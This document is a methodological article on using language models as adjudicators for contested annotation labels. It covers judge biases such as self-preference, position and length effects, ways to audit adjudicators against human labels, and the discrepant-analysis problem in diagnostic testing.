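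The adjudicator's strictness can also change how two systems compare. If annotators disagree on 10% of one system's answers and 30% of another's, switching from an adjudicator that passes 30% of these contested answers to one that passes 70% adds 4 percentage points to the first system's score and 12 to the second's. The system with vaguer answers may gain the most from a lenient adjudicator.

*CAREBench* (June 2026), a child-safety test for language models, used a regression to separate strictness from favouritism. In simplified form, if $P$ is the probability that a judge calls a response unacceptable, then

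$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{constant} + \text{judge} + \text{response model} + \beta \times \text{same family}$$

The judge term measures strictness, and the response-model term measures how often a model's responses fail regardless of the judge. A negative $\beta$ means that judges are more lenient toward their own family, and the project found a modest effect in that direction. A tie-breaking pipeline can run the same regression if at least two adjudicators decide the same contested items. With only one adjudicator, a low pass rate could mean either a strict adjudicator or bad answers.

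### Avoiding "conflicting" and "not enough evidence"

Some tasks include labels that don't take a side. AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, has labels for evidence that supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. When the evidence conflicts and two annotators each notice a different side of it, one may choose "supports" and the other "refutes". The adjudicator then has to reject both answers to label the claim correctly.

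Xu (June 2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested how readily models do this. Four models received 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, along with the collected evidence and all four possible labels. The instructions explained when to use "conflicting", told the models not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three examples. Xu then repeated the test with only a short definition of each label. The table shows how often each model took a side anyway:

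| Model | Detailed instructions | Short definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The detailed instructions prevented 23 to 57 of these errors per model, but they also led each model to mislabel 2 to 15 more of the roughly 100 one-sided claims as conflicting. A project that wants its adjudicator to use such labels should therefore start by describing them in detail.

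One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. This panel took a side on 28 of the 150 claims, with confidence above 0.85 on 24 of those 28, so flagging low-confidence answers would miss most of these errors.

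Models often take a side even when they can identify the conflict. Xu asked the models in a separate conversation whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict on 29 of the 44 claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. They reported a conflict on only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had labelled correctly. The question was not reliable enough with the other two models. A project can ask its adjudicator the same question and send the item to a person when the answer contradicts the label.

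Panels can make the problem worse, though the evidence is limited. When Xu removed "conflicting" from the list of labels, the older panel took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims, compared with 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. The increase did not appear on a second collection. Voting also did harm with "conflicting" back on the list. In 13 of the 27 errors for which all three votes were available, two judges outvoted one who had chosen a label that didn't take a side.

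Two possible fixes also introduced errors. Labeling a claim "conflicting" whenever any judge did so cut the panel's side-taking from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%. Xu also had each model list the evidence on both sides before choosing a label. Three of the four models then took sides less often, but for GPT-5.6 Terra this removed 17 errors on conflicting claims and added 11 wrong "conflicting" labels on other claims.

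The true error rates are uncertain because AVeriTeC's own labels may be wrong. Two reviewers checked 20 claims for Xu. One thought three should count as conflicting and the other thought two should, but none of the claims they chose were the same.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in older models on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models often gave a neutral answer when asked directly, but took sides much more often when judging two opposing answers, even though they could declare a tie.

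### Favouring its own model or family

An adjudicator may have to grade text from its own model, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in Badshah and Sajjad's pipeline. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, September 2026) measured self-preference in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written each one.

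A judge that ranks its own answers first isn't necessarily biased, since they may be the best. The researchers therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

On average, each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a mean of 1.22.

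Counting how often each judge preferred its own answer would have been a misleading measure of self-preference, because the count also depends on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, so its self-preference was only +0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but it still ranked its weak answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

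Judges also tend to favor related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024, with no model judging its own text. Judges gave candidates from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same candidates. In *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), judges favored a related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings.

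Familiarity may explain part of judges' preference for responses from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of a text, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave words in their own family's responses about twice the probability they gave words in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. A judge may also rate a wrong answer highly because the judge would make the same mistake.

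Family preference isn't universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (June 2026) tested judges from three model families and found no significant preference in any of them after controlling for answer quality and for opinions that all the judges shared.

Judges in these studies rated whole answers, but an adjudicator often chooses between short labels. A label such as "late" has no recognisable style, so a preference for familiar writing could hardly affect the choice unless the adjudicator also reads the annotators' reasons. The adjudicator could still side with a related annotator if both make the same mistakes.

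To test whether an adjudicator favors annotators from its own developer, a project can have adjudicators from several developers decide the same contested items. Suppose OpenAI's adjudicator sides with OpenAI's annotator on 60% of them, and two adjudicators from other developers side with that annotator on 50% and 52%, an average of 51%. The estimated preference is 60 − 51 = 9 points. The baseline is the other adjudicators' average rather than 50% because the annotator may be right more often than its rival.

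### Favouring the first or last option

The order of the candidate labels can also affect an informed adjudicator's choice. In *PRIMEAPE*, twelve judges compared pairs of responses in both orders. In 15.0% of comparisons, they chose the response listed first both times, and in 4.2% they chose the one listed second both times. On average, they kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons.

Some judges prefer the last option instead. In *BayesJudge* (October 2026), changing the order of two summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. Always putting the preferred annotator's answer second could therefore help that annotator with one adjudicator and hurt it with another.

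Order matters less when a question has a clear answer and the model is strong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (April 2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. The strongest models changed only 0.5–6.2% of their answers. Small models changed 25–30%, but without favouring a position, so most of those changes were probably random. Contested items are likely to be harder than average, so a project should run the shuffling test on them.

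The test is to show each pair of candidate labels in both orders and count how often the winner changes. Some changes are random. If a model picks its preferred candidate with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order, the winner changes with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

If a model changes its verdict on more than 50% of pairs when the two options are swapped, the order itself affects its choice. In Awuni and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. A model that ignored the content and chose the first option with probability $q$ would change its verdict with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is about 79% when $q$ = 0.88. A rate below 50% doesn't rule out an order effect, so the project should also check whether one position wins more often.

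### Giving in to confident or longer reasons

An annotator's explanation may contain useful evidence, but it can also make a wrong label look better than it is. Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, a question and one proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The table shows the average share of answers that the judges rejected:

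| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made judges more likely to accept any answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra right answers they accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. Arguments that deliberately used persuasion techniques were no more effective than ordinary explanations. Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but GPT-5.6 Luna was misled on a second set of questions.

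Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can also make a strong judge too suspicious. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (April 2026) had models judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning. On one set, where only 23.2% of the answers were correct, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 66.4% without the reasoning and 79.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer when it saw the reasoning, down from 43.0% to 18.8%. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected more of the correct answers, up from about 9% to 44%. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than the one that wrote these answers, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

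Length can also influence a judge, although people tend to prefer longer answers too. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2% of the same ones. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher on average, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

When the adjudicator sees reasons for both labels, their effects on its decision may partly cancel out. A project can check this by having the adjudicator decide a sample of contested items three times: with no reasons, with both annotators' reasons, and with only one annotator's. If adding one side's reasons often changes the label, the adjudicator is too easily swayed by them. Comparing its decisions with human labels for the same sample would show whether the changes were improvements. Setting the same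 word limit for every annotator's reasons is a simple precaution.

### An adjudicator that was also an annotator

If one annotator also adjudicates and always repeats its first answer, its label becomes the final one for every disputed item. It also gave the shared label on every agreed item, so the pipeline's final labels are identical to that model's own. The other annotators add to the cost without changing any labels.

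In Negi and colleagues' study, the adjudicator saw all three sets of labels, including its own, so the other labels could affect the result only by leading it to change its first label. A project that uses this arrangement should count how often the adjudicator changes its first label and how often the change is correct. If it rarely does, using that model alone would give almost the same labels for less money.

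The same concern applies, though less strongly, when the adjudicator and an annotator share only a developer. For example, GPT-6 Astra settled disputes involving GPT-6.1 Sol in the finite element study. Avoiding every shared developer can be difficult, as *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) illustrates. In that study, a second judge made the final decision when the first judge disagreed with an automatic text match, couldn't identify a chosen answer, or failed. Both judges always came from a different family than the model they were grading. But for answers by Claude models, the first judge was GPT-5.6 Luna and the second was GPT-5.6 Sol, so one OpenAI model checked another.

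When a project can avoid only one kind of overlap, which one to avoid depends on what the adjudicator reads. Overlap with the answer's author is probably the greater risk if the adjudicator grades a long answer, while overlap with an annotator matters more if it mainly compares the annotators' explanations.

### Which remedies work?

**Hiding names** does little about self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, their average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so they must have been responding mostly to the answers themselves. But names can cause a different bias. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tagging each summary with a supposed author moved 29–51% of verdicts toward the summary tagged as a language model's. Asking the judges to reason step by step made this worse, while the study's more careful prompt nearly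 eliminated it. Those judges were smaller, older models, but hiding names is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort.

Swapping the order of the options cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doubles the number of calls and leaves no winner when the verdict changes, so a person or another model has to decide. It also doesn't remove family preference. Awuni and colleagues found a family effect of 21 points among pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, compared with 6.7 over all pairs. The two figures come from different mixtures of judges and items, so they don't show that swapping increased the bias. Changing the option names is not a substitute for swapping. *When the Judge Acts* (October 2026) replaced the letters A to D with arbitrary codes, and a Qwen model still chose the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

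**A blind first verdict** shows what the adjudicator would decide without seeing the labels, but the annotators' reasons may still sway its final decision. Cai and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the judge solves the problem before evaluating the proposed answer, as well as prompts that urge caution. Both gave limited protection that varied between models. Only keeping the blind verdict as final removes that influence completely.

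An adjudicator from another developer can't favour its own model family if none of the annotators or graded models belong to that family, but it can still be too strict or share the annotators' mistakes. In Awuni and colleagues' study, panels in which one judge shared a family with a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. The study didn't test outside adjudicators as tie-breakers.

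*Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), which estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could affect, used several of these precautions. Three models from outside the original panel and four people chose between the project's label and an older one, with the sources hidden and the order random. The researchers warn that this comparison doesn't prove their labels were better. They had picked cases where their own label had a visible advantage, and the outside models may have agreed because recent models have similar views. They recommend choosing contested tasks at random, showing them in both orders, and using people who know the occupations.

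**A second adjudicator on a random sample** is a sensible proposal, but none of these studies tests it as a remedy. Suppose 20% of a collection is contested and two adjudicators each decide the same 200 contested items. The first passes 45% and the second 62%, and they disagree on 30%. Using the second throughout would raise the overall pass rate by an estimated 0.20 × 17 = 3.4 points. The standard error of the 17-point difference is

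$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 - 0.17^2}{200}} \approx 0.037$$

The 95% margin is therefore about 7.2 points on the contested items, or 1.4 points on the whole collection. If the project compares two systems whose scores differ by only two points, the choice of adjudicator could decide which one scores higher. Human labels for the roughly 60 items the adjudicators disagree on would show which adjudicator to trust more.

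## How should the adjudicator be checked against human labels?

A single accuracy figure for all the final labels can hide a useless adjudicator. Suppose the annotators disagreed on 15% of a dataset, and people who check a random sample find that 92% of the final labels are right. The labels the annotators agreed on might be right 95% of the time and the adjudicator's 75%. The total would also be 92% if the agreed labels were right 99.4% of the time and the adjudicator's 50%, which is no better than chance on yes/no labels. In the first case, the project should look for errors the annotators share, and in the second it should replace the adjudicator.

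The adjudicator therefore needs a test on the contested items, and the agreed items need an audit of their own.

### An audit protocol

1. Once the pipeline has finished, draw one random sample from the contested items and another from the agreed items. Leave out any item that helped to write the prompts.
2. Mix the two samples and give them to people who can't see the models' labels or reasons, or which group an item came from.
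3. Have at least two people label every item separately, with the same instructions as the models and at least the same source material.
4. Where the two differ, have a third person decide, still without seeing any model output.
5. Report how often the first two people agreed, separately for contested and agreed items.
6. Calculate the accuracy of the final labels in each group, then weight each figure by that group's share of the whole dataset.

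Human labelers should not know whether the two models agreed on an item, because they may search for a trap if the models disagreed and take less care if the models agreed.

If only one person labels each item, a mismatch could be the adjudicator's mistake or the person's. With two people, the adjudicator's agreement with each of them can be compared with their agreement with each other. If they agree with each other on 80% of the contested items, an adjudicator that matches each of them on 78% is doing about as well as another person would. The same 78% would be a poor result if the two people agreed on 97%.

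Rare labels may need their own samples. In the accounting study, 200 random items would contain only about nine labelled "complied". A team that cares about such a label can split each group again by final label, check more of the items with the rare label, and weight the results in the same way.

### A worked example

Take 10,000 items, of which the annotators contested 1,500. People check 200 items from each group.

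| | Contested | Agreed | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Labels found right | 150 (75%) | 190 (95%) | 92% (weighted) |
| 95% margin, in points | ±6.0 | ±3.0 | ±2.7 |
| Estimated wrong labels | 375 | 425 | 800 |

The overall accuracy is 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.92. Without the weights, it would be 340 right out of 400, or 85%. That is seven points too low because contested items make up half the sample but only 15% of the data.

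The standard error of the weighted figure also uses the weights:

$$\sqrt{0.15^2 \cdot \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200} + 0.85^2 \cdot \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} = \sqrt{0.000021 + 0.000172} \approx 0.0139$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of 2.7 points. The second term, from the agreed items, is 89% of the total variance. Each agreed label is more reliable than a contested one, but the squared weight of the agreed items is 32 times that of the contested items. Checking another 200 agreed items would cut the margin to 2.0 points, while checking another 200 contested items would cut it only to 2.6.

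A single random sample of 400 items would estimate overall accuracy just as precisely, but it would contain only about 60 contested items, so the margin of error on the adjudicator's accuracy would grow from 6 percentage points to 11.

The same human labels can show whether the adjudicator was worth having. Suppose the labels are yes/no and the better annotator was right on 110 of the 200 contested items. The adjudicator rejected that annotator's label 90 times, rightly on 65 items and wrongly on 25. The net gain is 40 items, or 20 points, with a margin of

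$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 - 0.20^2}{200}} \approx 0.089$$

where 0.45 is the share of items on which the two gave different labels. The adjudicator is therefore probably between 11 and 29 points better than the annotator on contested items. On the whole dataset, that is a gain of about 3 points.

A check that finds no mistakes needs a margin of error too. If people find none in 200 agreed items, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean almost 130 wrong labels among the 8,500.

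### What happens when checkers see the models' labels?

Some projects show people the model's label and ask them to correct it, because approving a label seems like less work than assigning one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (July 2025) tested the effect on subjective tasks, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 labels. People who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels moved toward the model's. The suggestions also made people more confident, but not faster.

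The researchers then scored models against two sets of labels, one from people who had seen suggestions and one from people who had not. The models' F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, was higher against the first set, by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

A much smaller check found that seeing the model's labels had a weaker effect. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (November 2025), two people reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70–80% of the time. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the labels stayed visible for the next 160 texts. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The reviewers were also told to judge intuitively, with no definitions of the labels, which may have kept agreement low in both conditions.

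In the worked example, the adjudicator was wrong on 50 of the 200 contested items. If human checkers saw its labels and accepted a third of those mistakes as correct, its measured accuracy would rise from 75% to about 83%. Checking more items would not help, because the checkers would accept mistakes on those too.

A project can still use the model's second opinion if it saves each human label before showing the person the model's label and letting them revise. The revised labels may be better because people can correct their mistakes. But only the original labels are independent of the model, so the project should report the model's accuracy against both sets.

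### The Copilot study: 71 checked tasks

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, October 2026) studied what people ask Microsoft Copilot to do with images, and whether published AI benchmarks test the same abilities. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled tasks from 253 benchmarks with any of ten abilities, such as reading text or generating code. Both models judged that 864 of the tasks involved an image. They chose the same set of abilities for 364 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided the other 500.

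One person then checked 71 of the 500. The researchers had sorted them by how much the annotators' sets overlapped, measured as the number of abilities in both sets divided by the number in either:

| Overlap between the two sets | Contested tasks | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| Below 0.34 | 121 | 30 |
| 0.34 to 0.67 | 328 | 20 |
| Above 0.67 | 40 | 10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and the person had a kappa of 0.579 and an average F1 of 0.761. The paper reports higher agreement between the two annotators on all the image tasks, with a kappa of 0.679 and an F1 of 0.802. The two pairs of figures cover different tasks, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the adjudicator did badly.

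The annotators' figures include the 364 tasks on which their sets were identical, so their F1 there was 1 by definition. Their average on the other 500 must therefore have been about

$$\frac{864 \times 0.802 - 364}{500} \approx 0.66$$

On contested tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the person more closely (0.76) than the annotators matched each other (0.66). The real difference may be larger, because the sample overrepresents strong disagreements. The two rows with the least overlap make up 58% of the checked tasks (41 of 71) but only 26% of the contested ones. Kappa can't be corrected in this way because it isn't an average over tasks.

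Sampling more of the strong disagreements was reasonable, since an adjudicator matters most there. But the results then need weighting to describe all 500 tasks, and the paper mentions no weighting. If GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on strong disagreements, the published figures understate its overall performance.

The audit's reconciliation step could also have pushed the figures up. The main text calls the audit blinded, but according to the appendix, the person first judged each task independently and then reconciled that judgement with the models' labels to produce the reference label. Also reporting agreement with the person's first judgements would have shown how much reconciliation changed the figures.

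Only one person labelled the 71 tasks, so we can't measure how well people agree on them. The closest substitute comes from another part of the study, where two people labelled 200 Copilot conversations with the same ten abilities and reached an F1 of 0.783 with each other. This is only a rough guide, because the material was different and each conversation could have at most two labels, but it suggests that 0.76 is not far from human agreement.

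The larger gap is that nobody checked the 364 agreed tasks (42% of the total). The audit also left out tasks on which the annotators disagreed about whether there was an image. These omissions could affect the study's conclusions. For example, Ye and colleagues found only three benchmark tasks that combine generating code with recognising what is in an image, although 3.9% of real conversations combine the two. If both annotators had overlooked code generation on three more such tasks, the true count would be six, and an audit of contested tasks could not have revealed the error. Checking about 70 of the agreed tasks would have been a better use of a second person's time than checking more contested ones.

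### A review in which people checked everything

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, April 2026, later revised) reviews 257 papers about how to evaluate language technology and tags each with the concerns it raises, from a list of 22. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 gave identical tags to 217 papers, with a kappa of 0.835. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 40. It read each paper along with both models' summaries and tags, and could keep either set or write a better one. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard checked all the papers in both groups, those the two models agreed on and those GPT-6 Astra decided.

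The agreement is high partly because people had already assigned each paper to a broad topic. Unless a paper was marked "general", the models could choose only from the tags under its topic. For papers about reporting, there were only two.

The three researchers then checked every tag in all 257 papers against the source text and looked for concerns that the models had missed. The paper does not report how often they overruled the adjudicator on the 40 papers or the annotators on the other 217. However, the team says it documented its corrections, and the paper's files contain the automatic tags, the adjudicator's decisions and the final tags, so a few lines of code should be enough to count both.

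The counts matter less for the review's own findings, since people approved the final tags. They would help other projects decide whether to use the method without a full human check. If people changed the tags on 2% of the agreed papers, another project might reasonably check only a sample of those papers, but 15% would be a good reason not to.

A low count could mean that the models tagged the papers well, or that the reviewers, who saw the proposed tags, accepted them too readily. Missing tags are a particular worry, because a reviewer has to think of a tag before noticing that it isn't there. Having someone tag 50 of the papers from scratch would help to tell the two explanations apart.

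The 40 adjudicated papers are also too few to predict how well GPT-6 Astra would do on others. If the researchers had corrected its decisions on four of them, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

### Judges match people less well where people differ

Contested items often divide people too, so even a sound adjudicator will usually score lower on them than a model scores on a whole dataset.

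*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, August 2026) measured the effect with a dataset called UPHELD. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations, and AI models wrote alternative versions of individual turns. Five people compared each alternative with the original for content and style, and judged whether it was a reasonable reply. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same score in only about a quarter of cases.

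The table shows how well a judge model agreed with the most common human score, depending on how many people had chosen it:

| People who chose the most common score | Judge answering yes or no | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Items that divide people may be harder for the judge, but their human labels are also less reliable, because when only two of five people choose a score, another five might well have favoured a different one. Subasic and colleagues' results for a simple formula, which only measures how much of the wording of two texts appears in the same order, suggest that unreliable labels are part of the explanation. The formula's correlation with the human content scores also rose, from 0.56 on the most divided items to 0.68 on the unanimous ones. The formula doesn't have to interpret the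 conversation, so it can't misunderstand a difficult one, although the unanimous items may also be more extreme, with texts that are either nearly identical or completely different.

An audit should therefore report the adjudicator's accuracy separately for items on which the first two people agreed and items on which they disagreed. In the worked example, suppose they agreed on 130 of the 200 contested items and the adjudicator matched them on 111, or 85%. On the other 70, it matched the third person's decision on 39, or 56%. The total is still 150 out of 200, but 31 of the adjudicator's 50 apparent mistakes are on items that people also found hard to settle.

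Errors in the human labels can also make an adjudicator look worse than it is. Suppose 10% of the human labels on yes/no items are wrong, independently of the adjudicator's mistakes. An adjudicator that is right on 81% of the items would appear right on only 75%. If misleading details lead the people and the adjudicator to make the same mistakes, its measured accuracy could instead be too high.

### The alternative annotator test

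None of these figures gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test for that purpose. At least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has five steps:

1. Set one person aside. On each item, find the share of the remaining people whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches that of the person set aside.
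2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper and easier the model is to use. The suggested values are 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
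4. Repeat this for each person, and adjust for the higher chance of a false positive when running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people label 100 items. Compared with the first person, the model is closer to the other two on 12 items, further from them on 18, and equally close on 70. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. The test uses the statistic

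$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences on individual items, here 0.547. If the people are experts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $t$ is −2.56, so the model wins against this person. If they are skilled annotators, $\varepsilon$ is 0.15 and $t$ is −1.64, which just misses the 5% threshold. The labels are identical in both cases, and the model did slightly worse than the person. The choice of $\varepsilon$ alone decides the result, so a project should fix it before collecting the labels.

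The test can be run on contested items alone. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, with a single adjustment across all the tests, and contested items can be treated as a domain. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026) offers a precedent, reporting separate tests on 74 questions of one type and 72 of another, with labels from three graduate students.

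But the test is difficult to use on contested items. When people disagree with each other, it is partly luck whether the model or the person set aside comes closer to the rest, so a good adjudicator can easily fail. A bad one can also pass if the people are careless enough. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise reporting how well the people agree and, if agreement is low, using more items and an $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. This can take a lot of labelling. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and the same pattern of results as in the example, the model would need about 500 items to win against the first person, even before the adjustment for several tests.

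*AltRA-Test* (November 2026) points out that the test also requires representative items, each labeled by several people. It proposes a version of the test for datasets where different people labeled different items. A sample of contested items represents only contested items, so passing the test on that sample does not cover items on which the weaker annotators agreed. For those items, the labels to test are the ones the weaker annotators shared.

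Passing also means only that the model matches a group of people about as well as one of them does, and a model can do this by nearly always giving the most common label. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on the factual consistency of summaries, people had given the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave the top score very often. It passed on this criterion and did far better than the other models, which gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Yet across all four criteria in that dataset, Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. An adjudicator could pass in the same way if one label dominates the contested items, so its accuracy on each label should be reported with the test result.

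Trying many adjudicators and reporting the one that passes can also give a misleading result. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (November 2026) applied the test to models that grade students' answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations tested (42%) passed. Some of those that passed may have been lucky on those particular items. A project that compares several adjudicators or prompts should choose among them on one set of human labels and run the test on another.

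## Can adjudicated labels serve as the answer key?

An answer key is the set of labels a project scores its models against. Adjudicated labels make a poor key for scoring the annotators that helped produce them, because every mistake the annotators share counts as a correct answer. Medical researchers faced the same problem when evaluating new laboratory tests and debated it at length in the 1990s.

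### Discrepant analysis

To measure how accurate a new test for an infection is, researchers need to know who is really infected. Often no perfect test exists, so they compare the new test with an older, imperfect one. If the older test misses infections that the new one finds, they count those correct results as false alarms.

Discrepant analysis is an attempt to correct this. Everyone takes both tests, and only people whose two results conflict take a third, called the resolver. Researchers treat results that agree as correct and use the resolver's result for everyone else. A tie-breaking pipeline with two annotators and yes/no labels follows the same rule.

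In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (March 2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works through an example with 220 people in which the resolver is always right.

| New test | Older test | People | Really infected | Counted as infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
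| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 0 |

The two tests agree on 211 people (95.9%). After the resolver settles the nine conflicts, the new test matches the revised results for 219 people (99.5%), but it is correct for only 212 (96.4%).

The effect on sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, is much larger. The new test finds 44 of 51 infections, or 86.3%, but appears to find 45 of 46, or 97.8%. Most of the gap comes from the six infected people whom both tests missed. They never took the third test, so the analysis counts them as healthy.

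*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) made this criticism of studies of new DNA tests for chlamydia. The method's estimates were too high, and even a perfect resolver did not remove the bias. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the bias is usually upward. William Miller's article from the same year, subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right", reached a similar conclusion.

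The revision can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the new test's apparent agreement can only stay the same or rise. FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. In the example, coin flips would settle 4.5 of the nine conflicts in the new test's favor on average, raising agreement from 95.9% to 98.0%.

The underlying fault is that the new test helps to set the standard by which researchers judge it. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, write the standard as a formula. Let $X$ be the new test's result, $Z_1$ the older test's and $Z_2$ the resolver's, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The final result is

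$$Z = XZ_1 + X(1 - Z_1)Z_2 + (1 - X)Z_1Z_2$$

This is the majority vote of the three tests, and $X$ has one of the votes.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the cases where two tests disagree. It requires resolving those cases with a true reference standard and also applying that standard to at least some of the people on whom the tests agree.

The conflicts do show which test is right more often. In the example, the new test was right in eight of the nine. The two tests were right or wrong together on everyone else, so the true difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the conflicts and is (8 − 1)/220, or 3.2 percentage points. But counting errors only in the conflicts gives 1 for the new test and 8 for the older one, when the true totals are 8 and 15.

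### What can be said for it?

Discrepant analysis has had few defenders, but comparing a new test directly with a bad old one can give a worse answer. Subtil and colleagues compared several methods on a hypothetical test that detects 90% of infections and correctly clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). One person in ten is infected. Two older tests are available, and each finds only 60% of infections and clears 95% of healthy people. If the three tests make independent errors, their formulas give these results:

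| Standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| One older test | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Infected only if both older tests are positive | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 93.8% | 89.5% |

Discrepant analysis comes closest on both measures, and it remained the best method for most of the values Subtil and colleagues tried. But this result depends heavily on the tests' errors being independent. When the new test and the first older test tended to miss the same patients, other methods estimated sensitivity better.

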